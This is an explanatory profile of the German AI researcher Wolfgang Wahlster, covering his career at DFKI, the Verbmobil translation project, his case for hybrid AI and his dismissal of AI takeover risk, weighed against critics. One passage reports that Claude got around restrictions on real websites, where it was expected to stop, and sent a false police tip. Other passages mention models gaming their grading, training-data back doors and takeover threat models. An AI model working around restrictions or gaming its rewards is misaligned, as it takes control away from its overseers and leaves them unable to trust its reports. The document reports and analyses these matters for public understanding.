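# Wolfgang Wahlster on AI Risk and German AI Policy

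## Who is Wolfgang Wahlster, and what did he build?

Wolfgang Wahlster, born in Saarbrücken in 1953, is a German computer scientist best known for software that converses with people and translates what they say. He led the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) for three decades, first as scientific director and later as chief executive. He has advised the federal government on AI. He has publicly called an AI takeover science fiction, while naming software errors, cyberattacks and criminal misuse as real dangers.

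Wahlster's opinions carry weight in Germany because he trained so many of the country's AI researchers. According to DFKI's *Professor Wolfgang Wahlster Honored with the Rudolf Diesel Medal 2025* (2025), he took up Germany's first chair of artificial intelligence in 1982, at the age of 29. He has since supervised 77 doctoral theses, and 22 of those students are now professors, according to Saarland University's *Wolfgang Wahlster awarded the Konrad Zuse Medal* (2025).

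In the debate he has joined, a superintelligence means a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of thinking. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some researchers think a superintelligence would pose such a risk.

A knowledge-based system reasons with facts and rules that people have written in formal terms. For example, a medical program might use rules that link symptoms to illnesses. In machine learning, developers fit a model to data instead of writing its rules by hand. Large language models, which power ChatGPT and similar chatbots, are neural networks trained on vast amounts of text. A neural network is a web of simple computing units, and training strengthens or weakens the connections between them. Wahlster began his career when knowledge-based systems dominated the field, and his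 best-known project combined them with machine learning.

### From Hamburg to Saarbrücken

Wahlster studied computer science, physics and theoretical linguistics at the University of Hamburg from 1972 to 1977. He stayed on as a researcher and project leader, and took his doctorate in 1981 with a thesis on how a dialogue system can explain its conclusions. The dates come from *Lebenslauf des 1. Vizepräsidenten* (2020), a CV issued by the Society of German Natural Scientists and Physicians (GDNÄ), which he led as president in 2017 and 2018. He held the Saarbrücken chair from 1982 until 2019.

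Wahlster became DFKI's founding scientific director when it opened in 1988, and in 1997 he took over its entire management. He stepped down in early 2019, and Jana Koehler succeeded him as chief executive. Antonio Krüger, a former doctoral student of Wahlster's, now holds the job. Wahlster still advises the management on strategy as "chief executive advisor" and mentors start-ups.

His standing abroad comes partly from serving on the board of the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley since 1987 and from his membership of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences. *Innovation zwischen den Schichten* (Pollert, 2025), the booklet for the Rudolf Diesel Medal, also lists his seats on advisory boards in the United States, Japan and Korea. In Germany, he won the Federal President's German Future Prize in 2001.

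He received the Diesel Medal on 10 July 2025, in the category "Best Innovation Promotion". About sixty technology directors, mostly from medium-sized companies, choose the winners, so the award reflects his reputation in industry more than any single scientific result. That September, he received the equivalent honor from scientists, the Konrad Zuse Medal, which is the German Informatics Society's highest award.

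### How DFKI works

DFKI dates from the first commercial boom in knowledge-based systems. Wahlster (2017) said in *Ansprache des Stiftungsprofessors 2017 beim Fundraising Dinner*, a speech in Mainz, that the federal research ministry and a group of IT companies set it up together. It is a non-profit limited company, and around 2022 it listed BMW, Airbus, Bosch, SAP, Google, Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia among its shareholders. Companies sit on its supervisory board with the federal government, four German states, several universities and the Fraunhofer Society, a large applied research organisation.

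Unlike most public research institutes in Germany, DFKI receives no basic grant to cover its running costs and has to win its money project by project. Its entry in the parliamentary lobby register, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), lists 2024 grants of about €26.8 million from the research ministry, €13.6 million from the economics ministry and €9.8 million from the European Commission. With grants from other ministries, the states and smaller bodies, public funding came to roughly €73 million. That total excludes contract work for companies, which DFKI ranks as its second-largest source of income. Intel and Google also donated more than €500,000 between them for basic research. For comparison, DFKI put its entire financial volume for 2017, near the end of Wahlster's time in charge, at €45.9 million.

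Researchers apply for each public grant separately, and a scientific advisory board of outside experts audits the progress and results of state-funded projects twice a year. DFKI's *Company Profile*, which is undated but uses ministry names introduced in 2025, lists about 960 researchers and administrators and 600 graduate students working on more than 560 projects.

DFKI brings its results to companies by building prototypes and product functions with industrial partners and by developing solutions that those partners can patent. Its staff also leave to start their own firms, and Pollert credits Wahlster with fostering more than 100 such spin-offs.

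In its register entry, DFKI names Wahlster as one of seven people who represent its interests to parliament and government. This work took up only a tenth of one full-time post in 2024, and DFKI declares no attempt to change a particular law. Still, when Wahlster recommends public spending on applied AI, he is recommending the kind of funding his institute depends on.

### Verbmobil: following one sentence

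Verbmobil was an attempt to translate spontaneous speech, including hesitations and unfinished sentences, as two people discussed business. It ran from 1993 to 2000 with Wahlster as scientific director, according to Springer's biographical note on him. The research ministry funded it, with additional money from industrial partners. The first phase alone involved 150 researchers and engineers at 29 partner organisations.

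Verbmobil's designers began with a scenario in which a German and a Japanese businessperson negotiated in English. Whoever got stuck could press a button, speak their own language and have the machine translate into English. By the end of the project, Verbmobil translated in both directions and could be used by mobile phone, but it still handled only a few subjects, chiefly appointments and travel. DFKI's project web page, *Verbmobil*, lists a vocabulary of 1,292 words for the 1995 demonstrator and about 2,500 for the 1997 prototype. The final German recogniser had a vocabulary of 10,157 words.

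*The RWTH System for Statistical Translation of Spoken Dialogues* (Ney, Och and Vogel, 2001), by the Aachen group that built one of Verbmobil's translation components, includes the example "Wir treffen uns vor dem Frühstück" ("We'll meet before breakfast"). The German word "vor" can mean "before" or "in front of", so a careless translator would write "in front of breakfast".

The speech recogniser turns the sound into a graph of scored guesses about which word was spoken when. These alternatives matter because even in the final tests the recognisers got about a quarter of the words wrong. Another module marks stresses and phrase boundaries, and identifies whether the intonation is that of a question or a statement. A third looks for places where speakers correct themselves ("on Monday, no, Tuesday") and adds the corrected version to the graph as another path.

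Several translation methods then go to work at the same time. Wahlster, in *Verbmobil*, the project's final book, counts five. Tidhar and Küssner, in *Learning to Select a Good Translation*, describe the four that handled German and English:

- The "deep" method is a knowledge-based system. Parsers analyse the grammar and build a formal representation of the meaning, transfer rules convert this into an English structure, and a generator produces the sentence. About 600 hand-written rules help to settle ambiguities from the context.
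- The statistical method learned from some 58,000 pairs of German and English sentences. For a German sentence *f* it searches for the English sentence *e* with the highest value of Pr(*e*) × Pr(*f*|*e*). The first factor measures how likely *e* is as a piece of English, and the second how likely the German words are, given that *e* is what they mean.
- The dialogue-act method classifies the utterance as a suggestion, a rejection, a greeting and so on, extracts the essentials such as date and place, and puts them into a ready-made English pattern.
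- The example-based method looks up the most similar sentence in a store of existing translations and swaps in the right names and dates.

The statistical method used neighbouring words to translate "vor", without being given a rule for it. In the Aachen group's tests on typed text, it produced "We meet before the breakfast" and, when "Hotel" replaced "Frühstück", "We will meet in front of the hotel". It also mistranslated a sentence about a meeting that lasts until five o'clock as "The meeting is to five".

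The system now has up to four translations of each segment and must speak only one. Every method attaches a confidence value between 0 and 100 to its output, but each calculates that value in its own way, so an 80 from one may be worth less than a 40 from another. Tidhar and Küssner therefore rescaled them. If *c* is the confidence that method *m* reports for a segment, the selection module computes

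(*a*ₘ × *c* + *b*ₘ) × length of the segment in milliseconds

and adds up the results along each possible sequence of segments. The sequence with the highest total wins, even if its parts come from different methods, and a speech synthesiser reads it out.

To set the constants *a*ₘ and *b*ₘ, annotators picked the best combination of segments for each test utterance. Each choice implied that the chosen combination should score higher than the alternatives. The choices often contradicted one another, so an algorithm searched for the constants that satisfied as many of them as possible.

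Bub, Wahlster and Waibel reported in *Verbmobil* that the first-phase prototype translated 74.2 percent of German utterances "approximately correctly", meaning that professional interpreters found the information preserved and the English understandable. The test used only words from the system's own list. None of the three translation methods then available exceeded 51.9 percent alone, so combining them added more than 22 points. In *Robust Translation of Spontaneous Speech*, Wahlster (2001) reported that more than 80 percent of the final system's translations were approximately correct and that 90 percent of dialogue tasks succeeded. He concluded that speech translation needs the "combined muscle" of deep methods and shallow ones, which do without a full analysis of grammar and meaning.

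The final evaluation in spring 2000 complicates that lesson. Evaluators judged each method separately on more than 9,000 turns of dialogue, and Ney and colleagues reported these error rates:

| Method | Sentences translated wrongly |
|---|---|
| Statistical | 29% |
| Example-based | 52% |
| Dialogue-act | 60% |
| Deep | 62% |

Ney's group had built the winning system, but the evaluation took place at the University of Hamburg, and the gap is too wide to attribute to bias. If Wahlster's 80 percent comes from the same evaluation, which is not certain, combining the methods gained roughly nine points over the statistical method alone. But the statistical method, which had learned from data, now contributed most of the performance, and the method with the most hand-written linguistics was the weakest.

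Daimler-Benz and IBM reused parts of the software in their own speech and language systems. DFKI goes further and credits Wahlster's language research with laying the foundation for today's voice assistants and chatbots. That is fair with regard to the task, since he was working on spoken dialogue with computers decades before most people had tried it. It is generous about the technique, because large language models learn language from text and contain no transfer rules or dialogue-act patterns.

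### Software that adapts to its user

Verbmobil was one of more than 60 projects on "intelligent user interfaces" in which Wahlster has been a principal investigator since 1975, according to the lecture archive VideoLectures in its profile *Wolfgang Wahlster*. Such interfaces let people deal with programs in the ways they deal with each other. The projects share an aim he stated in his 2017 Mainz speech, that people should no longer have to adapt to technology, because technology can adapt to each of them. Verbmobil did this by accepting ordinary speech from any speaker, without requiring careful commands.

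Other projects used a technique called user modelling. The program stores assumptions about what the user knows and wants and adapts its answers accordingly, so an expert gets a shorter explanation than a beginner. Wahlster was already working on explanations of this kind in HAM-ANS, an early dialogue system.

SmartKom, which he directed from 1999 to 2003, added gesture to speech. A user could point at something on a display and ask about "this one", and the program had to combine the two signals to understand the question. SmartWeb took the idea to mobile devices. It was meant to let users ask questions in their own words and get an answer instead of the list of pages that search engines then returned. It used the semantic web, a scheme for labelling online content so that programs can process its meaning as well as display it. Wahlster again worked on mobile access to the semantic web in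 THESEUS, a larger German research programme on semantic technologies.

The research at Saarland University on "resource-adaptive cognitive processes" was about how people and programs can reach a decent result when time, memory or attention is limited. An assistant based on this work would estimate how hurried or distracted its user is and adjust what it says. For example, it would give a traveller who is late for a flight the gate number and the direction to run in, and leave the rest for later.

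## Why does he reject the idea that AI could threaten humanity?

Wahlster set out his view most fully in a 2015 interview with Computerwoche, a German IT magazine, and returned to it in his Mainz speech of April 2017. He argues that machines learn differently from people, that they lack common sense and social and emotional intelligence, and that researchers want to build assistants rather than artificial humans. He also blames popular writers for inflating public expectations of AI. He made both statements years before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

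The magazine first asked Wahlster about warnings from "prominent entrepreneurs and scientists". Readers would probably have thought of Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, and the physicist Stephen Hawking, though neither the interviewer nor Wahlster named them. In 2014 Musk had called AI potentially "more dangerous than nukes", and Hawking had told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Wahlster replied that more than thirty years in the field had given him ever more respect for human intelligence. He called it "science fiction" to claim that AI could take on a life of its own and threaten humanity.

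### A different way of learning

Wahlster told the interviewer that machine learning differs in principle from human learning. He said that programs already beat people at finding regularities in very large amounts of data, but had so far acquired only very limited common sense. He could see no superintelligence building up in software such as route planners, recommendation systems and voice assistants like Siri, however complex it was.

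In Mainz, Wahlster said that AI researchers draw on what is known about the brain without trying to simulate it, much as aircraft engineers drew on birds without copying them. He added that copying the brain exactly would make little sense, because brains have limits that machines can overcome, just as birds struggle to fly in extreme conditions.

This comparison weakens his case. Aircraft differ greatly from birds yet fly faster and higher than any of them, so a machine that learns differently from people might also outdo them. The difference gives some reason to doubt that AI would develop human motives, such as a craving for power, but the more careful warnings do not depend on such motives. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Handelsblatt (2026) that people who build systems more powerful than themselves, without being able to control them, will lose any say over their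 own existence. He compared their position to that of chimpanzees beside humans. His argument depends on which side has more power, not on how the machine learned what it knows.

### Four kinds of intelligence

Wahlster's second argument is about what machines cannot do. In the Mainz speech he divided intelligence into four dimensions and compared people with the AI of the day. The slides for his first lecture there, Wahlster (2017), in *Künstliche Intelligenz versus menschliche Intelligenz*, turn the comparison into marks:

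| Kind of intelligence | AI | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Sensorimotor (perceiving and moving) | + | ++ |
| Cognitive | ++ | + |
| Emotional | − | ++ |
| Social | − | ++ |

He gave AI the higher cognitive mark because it leads in some areas that require quick analysis of large amounts of data and many options. His example in *Künstliche Intelligenz für den Menschen* (Wahlster, 2018), a summary of the lectures, was the defeat of the world's best chess and Go players. For the other three rows, he liked to point to robot football. DFKI's robots had won the world championship five times but could not match the ball skills of human internationals. He joked that they also passed far too little and preferred to score goals themselves.

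The lecture slides describe the pattern as a paradox in which hard problems are easy for AI and easy problems are hard. Computers could find faults in a chip, beat a chess master or optimise steel production, but they could not change a SIM card, understand a joke or comfort a child. Wahlster linked the everyday skills to an early stage of evolution and the expert ones to a late stage. The roboticist Hans Moravec had argued in the 1980s that the older skills are harder to reproduce because evolution has had far longer to perfect them. Wahlster did not think machines lacked computing power. By his figures, the fastest supercomputer of 2017 could already do about nine times as many calculations per second as a human brain.

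He had been blunter in 2015, when he told Computerwoche that machines did not even reach preschool level in everyday intelligence. They had little chance of solving problems that involved a lot of uncertainty and vagueness, or that offered little past experience to draw on. No AI system at the time could teach a child to ride a bicycle, and he saw no reason why one should, since parents could do it with empathy.

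All of this was a fair description of AI in 2015, but those weaknesses may not be permanent. Wahlster was careful to speak of "today's" systems and of what machines had learned "so far". When he asked in Mainz whether AI was better than the human brain, he answered "not for a long time yet". That forecast about timing cannot support the much stronger claim that a takeover is science fiction. Part of his list is also out of date. Chatbots now explain jokes and work from vague instructions, although robots remain clumsy compared with people.

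Wahlster has barely changed the table. He showed it again in September 2024, nearly two years after ChatGPT came out, in a talk for medium-sized companies. *Künstliche Intelligenz* (Wahlster, 2024), the slides for that talk, gives AI the same four marks as in 2017. The only difference is that humans have dropped from ++ to + in social intelligence, which may be a slip. The answer to whether AI is better than people is still "not for a long time yet". The scale may have too few grades to show progress, but it is hard to believe that language models had made no difference to any row.

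It is also unclear how reassuring the table is. A system could do great damage through cognitive skill alone, for example by breaking into computers, and Wahlster gives machines the top mark for cognitive skill. The minus he gives them for emotional intelligence is hardly a comfort if the system is powerful. On the other hand, anyone who wants to take over a society has to persuade, deceive or organise people. If machines were as socially weak as he says, that would be a serious obstacle for as long as the weakness lasted.

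### What researchers intend

Wahlster's third argument is that nobody in his field is trying to build a rival to humanity. In 2015 he said that AI research aimed to supplement human perception, movement, learning and planning where people could use help, not to create a "digital homunculus", the artificial little man of alchemical legend. Two years later he said that human and machine intellect should solve problems together and that AI should make up for known human deficits. People would still make the final decision, so a pilot, for instance, must be able to switch off an autopilot that is clearly malfunctioning.

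This describes DFKI accurately, but other organisations had other aims. DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, had set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human intellectual abilities. The Computerwoche interviewer said that companies were doing research in this direction and asked whether a superintelligence might result. Wahlster answered that heavy investment by internet companies quickly produces hype. He may have been right about the hype, but we cannot tell from this whether the companies could succeed.

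Good intentions would not rule out the threat anyway, and Wahlster's own account of machine learning explains why. He told his Mainz audience that when a system learns from masses of data, an AI system, not a programmer, creates the software. In 2015 he had conceded that no human can follow in detail how a complex learning method arrives at its results. Developers choose the training data and what to reward, and then have to test the result. In an interview published by the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2023), an expert who opposed a pause in AI training granted that probably nobody knows how to make extremely powerful systems always reliable, honest and harmless.

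Evidence from practice came in October 2026, when the American AI company Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, during tests and internal work. In most cases Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. That month, the Fortune report *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* described a July case in which one version of Claude sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website.

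Anthropic called the impact minimal, and nothing in these cases resembles an attempt to seize power. Wahlster could reasonably classify them as software errors, a danger he has always acknowledged. But Claude sometimes got around restrictions without anyone at Anthropic having intended it or written code telling it to, so there was no faulty line for a programmer to find and correct. Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

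### Prophets and professors

Wahlster has been harshest about the people who popularise superintelligence. The 2015 interviewer brought up Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author who expects AI to reach human level by 2029. Kurzweil also predicts a "singularity" around 2045, when technical progress becomes so fast that people merge with their machines. He looks forward to these changes, although the interviewer called him a sceptic. Wahlster complained that such promises frighten people. He said that scientists strongly disputed Kurzweil's theses, and that well-known American computer scientists had distanced themselves from his ideas about superintelligence and immortality.

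Wahlster saw this as an old problem. He said people without scientific standing in AI had used popular books to raise excessive hopes, first for neural networks and later for expert systems, which are knowledge-based systems that give specialist advice. When those hopes collapsed in the United States, so did research funding, in what the field calls "AI winters". He believed that Germany had escaped these winters by staying realistic. By 2017 he was speaking of "singularity prophets" and disciples of transhumanism, the movement that wants to overcome human limits through technology. He said they were stoking fears of enslavement by robots, taken straight from trivial science fiction novels.

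The history of hype gave him good reason for caution, but it also misled him. In 2015 he said that another bubble was forming around machine learning. Machine learning went on to produce ChatGPT and its successors, and in his 2024 talk he recommended generative AI to companies as help with mental work.

The claim that alarm about AI comes from outsiders was already weak in 2015. A year earlier, Russell had signed an article with Hawking and two other physicists urging people to take superintelligence seriously. Bomke (2026), in *It's time to get rid of the CEO*, notes that more than 1,500 universities use the AI textbook Russell co-wrote, and describes how he went from being optimistic about technology to warning about it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are even harder to dismiss as outsiders. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for the work on neural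 networks that made today's AI possible, and both now warn that AI could lead to human extinction. Their expertise does not make them right, and leading AI researchers now disagree about the danger. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with them, has long dismissed such fears.

Some of the insiders think there is little time left. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, spoke in Toronto in November 2026 of a "high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. According to *'Sock puppets'* (2026), a report in Forbes Australia, the worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Christiano could be as wrong about timing as earlier forecasters were. Still, the mechanism exposes a gap in Wahlster's third argument, since developers can sincerely want to build an assistant and end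 up rewarding something else.

In November 2015, a few months after the Computerwoche interview, Mannino, Althaus and colleagues (2015) replied to the sceptics in German, arguing in *Künstliche Intelligenz* that risks on this scale deserve to be taken very seriously even if they are improbable. Thomas Metzinger, a co-author, was then a philosopher at the university in Mainz where Wahlster would soon lecture. Their argument does not depend on when the danger might arrive. To answer it, Wahlster would have to show that the probability is negligible, but his evidence about robots and common sense shows at most that the danger was not close.

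### The 2023 letters and the German response

The argument reached a much wider public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The broadcaster DW reported that the letter called for a public and verifiable pause, which governments should impose if the laboratories would not agree. Bengio, Russell and Musk signed it. In May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

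Wahlster appears to have made no public comment on either text, or on extinction risk in the years since. Two of his colleagues at DFKI did comment, speaking for themselves. The language technology researcher Georg Rehm (2023) told a mailing list that the pause letter was "nothing but hype". Antonio Krüger, DFKI's chief executive, gave an interview in June 2023 headlined *Warum KI nicht die Menschheit auslöscht und wieso Open Source hilft* ("Why AI won't wipe out humanity and how open source helps").

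Holger Hoos, a professor of AI in Aachen, took the other side and signed the pause letter. In the Humboldt Foundation's *Europe must invest in AI*, he said that laboratories and governments should use the six months to find the weaknesses of current systems and work out what regulation was needed. He thought a much longer pause was unrealistic. He thought the letter mattered most for starting a public debate about whether to let this kind of technology "run wild".

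The two men differ on how to talk about AI. Wahlster said in 2017 that talking about AI as a complement to people would get society further than discussing superintelligence. Hoos thought a loud warning was useful because it made people talk. On practical matters they are closer than the signature suggests. Hoos worried about faulty software and the security holes it causes, much as Wahlster had in 2015. He also wanted Europe to spend about €10 billion on a public AI centre, partly so that smaller companies would not have to buy everything from large American companies.

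The Bundestag asked expert witnesses, including the legal scholar Philipp Hacker, about the letter. In *Artificial intelligence out of control?*, an interview with the novelist Karl von Wendt, Reinhard Heil observed that uncontrollable AI had long been only a science fiction theme, but that politicians and the media now argued about it. Von Wendt writes science fiction under the name Karl Olsberg and also campaigns on the risk.

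Germany is still divided over whether AI threatens humanity. In July 2026 a computer science professor in Potsdam assured readers of the Walsroder Zeitung that AI would not take over the world. In September the Stuttgart researcher Thilo Hagendorff said the opposite in Deutschlandfunk's *Ohne internationale Regulierung wird es superintelligente Maschinen geben, glaubt ein KI-Forscher* (2026). He said that superintelligent machines will come unless countries regulate AI together, and that it would be right to slow down. Daniel Sonntag, a scientific director at DFKI, is also worried. He told Müller, in *We’re Deploying Systems Faster Than We Can Build Safeguards*, that highly capable systems are spreading before society has established meaningful oversight. Sonntag does not share the enthusiasm for AGI either, and defends "weak AI", meaning systems for particular tasks.

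### The dangers he does accept

Wahlster has never claimed that AI is safe. He told Computerwoche that the fears Kurzweil provokes must be taken "very seriously", and that researchers should address the risks of self-learning systems openly. In Mainz he wanted citizens' forums to discuss the ethical and legal questions early, to prevent "the feeling of a loss of control" and the public resistance that follows. So he treated loss of control mainly as a problem of public confidence, while Russell and Christiano use the term to mean that people could actually lose control of AI.

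The first danger he named in 2015 was unreliable software. He said that large AI systems almost always contain programming errors, so nobody should rely on them completely. Researchers can use automated logic to prove that a small, safety-critical module is free of such errors, but they cannot do this for a whole system. He also demanded that learning systems explain their proposals to the person responsible.

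He was particularly worried about cyberattacks on AI systems. The software is so complex, he said, that people may not notice at once when it starts to behave abnormally. In his 2024 slides, he adds that attackers can use training data to plant hidden "back doors" in a system. This concern is hard to reconcile with his confidence that people will stay in charge. The pilot in his analogy can switch off an autopilot that is clearly malfunctioning, but people have no reason to switch off a system whose faults they haven't noticed. This applies whether the fault comes from a hacker or from the training itself.

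The last danger is deliberate misuse. In 2015 he mentioned terrorists and the financial underworld. By 2017 he was calling misuse the main danger, "as with every high technology", and had added totalitarian states to the list. He also expected AI to help defend against misuse. DFKI had just presented a program that searched for earlier uses of a picture to spot some kinds of fake news, such as old photographs taken out of context.

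Wahlster described the misuse of AI as ordinary crime that technology makes easier, and events have borne him out. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. The centre found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but otherwise not new, and said that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them.

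His mention of totalitarian states implies a larger risk than he seems to have intended. A dictatorship that used AI to watch everyone and crush all opposition might never fall. That would be an existential catastrophe even if humanity survived, and it could happen without the AI having a will of its own.

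## What kind of AI does he think people can trust?

Wahlster wants hybrid AI, which combines machine learning with explicitly represented knowledge and reasoning. He expects it to explain its proposals and leave the decision to a person. During the Covid-19 pandemic, he and Tanja Rückert, who ran Bosch's building technology division, gave a joint interview titled *Was kann KI, was soll KI, was darf KI?* In it, Wahlster said that AI can succeed only if people trust it, and that only self-explaining systems will earn that trust. The training data must also be free of errors and prejudice.

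### Four phases of AI history

In his Mainz speech of April 2017, Wahlster divided the history of AI into four phases. In the first, researchers looked for one universal method, a "general problem solver". Their programs could do simple mathematics, solve puzzles and play easy board games, but Wahlster considers the approach a failure because human intelligence does not follow a single pattern of thought.

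Knowledge-based systems came next. They gave advice, diagnosed faults and configured products, with some commercial success. But people had to write and maintain all the knowledge by hand, which was slow and expensive. In *Erklärbare KI*, an interview with the DFKI researcher Rolf Drechsler, Wenke (2026) gives the example of a rule that a chair has four legs, a seat and a back. Anyone can understand that rule, but an office chair on a single column needs an exception.

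The third phase began when the internet supplied masses of data. Programs could learn to recognise speech and images or to translate without a hand-made knowledge base. Wahlster thought this approach had also reached its limits. He said that humanity had built up its knowledge over thousands of years and that a machine could hardly acquire it through statistical learning from observations. Rückert described a more practical limit: developers have millions of pictures of cars in traffic but few of construction vehicles, so a system learns the common cases and misses the rare ones.

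The fourth phase combines the methods of the second and third. A slide from Wahlster's first Mainz lecture shows what he hoped to gain:

| Kind of system | Bottleneck | Effort | Ability to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventionally programmed | Programmer | High, and costly to adapt | Low |
| Knowledge-based | Knowledge base | High, also for maintenance | Good |
| Learning | Training data | Low, and easy to adapt | Poor |

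This history suits Wahlster because it ends with the approach he favours, which he had already used in Verbmobil in the 1990s. But another slide in his lecture describes a trend towards "end-to-end" learning, in which developers stop dividing a problem into parts and train one neural network to produce the output directly from the input. The chip company Nvidia had trained such a network on 72 hours of driving video, and it steered a car without help 98 percent of the time on average. A history with end-to-end learning as its fourth phase would have been a better guide to the next few years.

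### How a hybrid system works

The same slides contain six rules for finding out what is wrong with a car. One says that if the starter works normally, the battery is fine. Another says that if the battery is fine, there is fuel in the tank and the fuel filter is dirty, then the fault is in the fuel line. Somebody has to tell the program about the filter. In a hybrid version, an image classifier could do it:

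1. Developers train the classifier on photographs of fuel filters that mechanics have labelled "clean" or "dirty". Nobody writes a rule about what dirt looks like.
2. A mechanic photographs the filter, and the classifier returns "dirty" with a score of 0.93.
3. The system accepts scores above 0.9, so it adds "the filter is dirty" to its list of facts. If the score were 0.6, it would ask the mechanic to look again.
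4. The mechanic reports that the starter works and the tank is half full. The first rule now tells the system that the battery is fine, and the second that the fuel line is faulty.

If the mechanic asks why, the system can list the facts and rules it used. The mechanic can check them, and an expert can correct a bad rule without retraining the classifier. But the system can't list facts and rules to show why the classifier labelled the photograph "dirty". Hybrid AI therefore shrinks the part that nobody can follow without removing it. If the classifier had wrongly labelled the filter clean, another of Wahlster's rules would have sent the mechanic to the ignition system, and the explanation would have looked just as clear.

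*Hybride KI*, a short guide from Plattform Lernende Systeme, the German expert network on whose steering committee Wahlster has served, says hybrid systems will need less data and energy and be easier to explain. But it also says that these systems are complex and that developers lack guidelines and benchmarks for them. The lack of benchmarks is a serious gap, because without them it is hard to show that a hybrid system outperforms one that has simply learned from more data.

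### The argument from Maxwell's equations

The guide's motto is that AI does not need to learn from data what humanity already knows. Wahlster had made the same point in Mainz with Maxwell's equations, the nineteenth-century laws of electricity and magnetism. He said it made no sense to have a computer run physics experiments and rediscover the equations from the results. People could put them straight into its knowledge base without training.

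This is good advice for an engineer who needs the equations, but it is weaker as an argument about what learning can achieve. *Introduction to ‘Cognitive artificial intelligence’* (Bundy, Chater and Muggleton, 2023) describes a program called DreamCoder that rediscovered Coulomb's law, which gives the force between two electric charges and is closely related to one of Maxwell's equations. A program that can rediscover known laws may also be able to find unknown ones. DreamCoder also supports Wahlster's case, however, because it combines neural networks with symbolic methods, which work on explicit rules and formulas.

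Large language models learned the equations from textbooks and web pages, a possibility his argument leaves out. They did no experiments, and no one entered the equations in a knowledge base. Wahlster came close to describing this when he said that developers could extract knowledge bases from text documents, but he expected the extracted knowledge to be explicit, so that people could inspect it. In a language model, the knowledge is spread over billions of numerical weights.

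### Explanations and the nuclear control room

Wahlster worked on explanations long before machine learning made them so difficult. His 1981 doctoral thesis was about dialogue systems that explain their own conclusions, including those that are only probable. This is manageable for a knowledge-based system, which can record the rules it applies and turn that record into sentences. If the sentences follow the record faithfully, they give a true and understandable account of how the program reached its conclusion.

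In 2015 Wahlster told Computerwoche that learning systems need an explanation component, because a neural network contains no list of rules that could be shown to the user. The component would show the user in understandable terms why the system proposes a decision. He said it should work in real time, answer critical questions and make the results "at least plausible".

Wahlster gave the example of a nuclear power station where an alarm goes off and a learning system recommends an emergency shutdown. The operator must be able to ask why, he said, and should not carry out the recommendation if he does not understand the explanation at all.

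He applied the same standard to medicine and warned against treating systems such as IBM's Watson as oracles. If Watson recommends a dangerous operation, it has to explain its reasons as a colleague would. Knowing that it has evaluated ten million data points is no use to the doctor, who is liable for the treatment just as he would be if he gave the wrong dose because of a misprint in a textbook.

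The rule suits the operation better than the reactor. Refusing to operate is often the cautious choice, at least until another doctor has looked at the case. Refusing to shut down a reactor could be the most dangerous choice available. Suppose the system is right with probability *p*, a needless shutdown costs *S*, and ignoring a real emergency costs *M*. On average, shutting down is cheaper whenever

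*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *S*

Suppose a needless shutdown costs €1 million and a missed accident costs €10 billion. Even if the system is right only one time in ten, ignoring it costs €1 billion on average, while obeying it costs €0.9 million. The operator should therefore shut the reactor down first and ask for the explanation afterwards. In the clearest emergencies, an automatic protection system shuts real reactors down when certain measurements cross fixed limits, whether or not the operator agrees.

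Wahlster's standard of plausibility causes a different problem, because an explanation can be plausible without being the reason for the output. For example, the system might have learned to recommend a shutdown whenever maintenance has just finished, because most emergencies in its training data happened then. Its explanation component might still point to a real drop in coolant pressure, which would make sense to the operator even though it had nothing to do with the recommendation. If the pressure later dropped without any recent maintenance, the system would not recommend a shutdown.

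Engineers can test the explanation by giving the system the same readings in a simulation, except with the pressure set back to normal. If it still recommends a shutdown, the explanation was wrong. An operator has no time for such experiments during an emergency, so the developers have to do them in advance.

Wahlster also said that the system has to convince the doctor. That is a risky design goal, because developers who reward a system for convincing doctors may end up with one that is persuasive even when it is wrong. Bundy and colleagues summarise a review of research on argument and explanation in which Hahn and Tešić stress that persuasion depends on more than the argument itself, for instance on who is making it.

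### Work with robots, and without drivers

Wahlster's ideal for the workplace is human-centred AI, which adapts to people and leaves them in charge. He described it most concretely to Computerwoche in 2015, using the example of a car factory. Older robots did welding and painting inside safety cages. The new, lighter ones would work next to people, for example on overhead jobs, and hand them the right part or tool at the right moment. To do this, a robot has to recognise what the worker is about to do and use its sensors to keep out of the way. Wahlster was confident that such robots could not injure anyone.

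Wahlster insisted that workers should set the pace and that robots should not order them around. But DFKI was also working on Hysociatea, a project on mixed teams of people and robots in which software helped assign each task to whoever was best suited to it. A worker who gets the next task from a computer has less control over the day than Wahlster's description suggests, even if the robots keep to the worker's pace.

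Outside the factory, he expected AI to relieve doctors and nurses of paperwork. In the interview with Rückert, he described early systems that record each step of the staff's work. Doctors and nurses then only have to check and confirm the record, which leaves them more time to talk to patients.

Wahlster acknowledged that AI could do more than assist people. In Mainz, he said that it could automate the jobs of taxi drivers, train drivers and even co-pilots. It would also take over some of the tasks of radiologists, lawyers, bank and insurance staff and software developers. "Yes, you heard right", he told his audience when he mentioned the programmers. He gave no dates or numbers, so the forecast is hard to refute.

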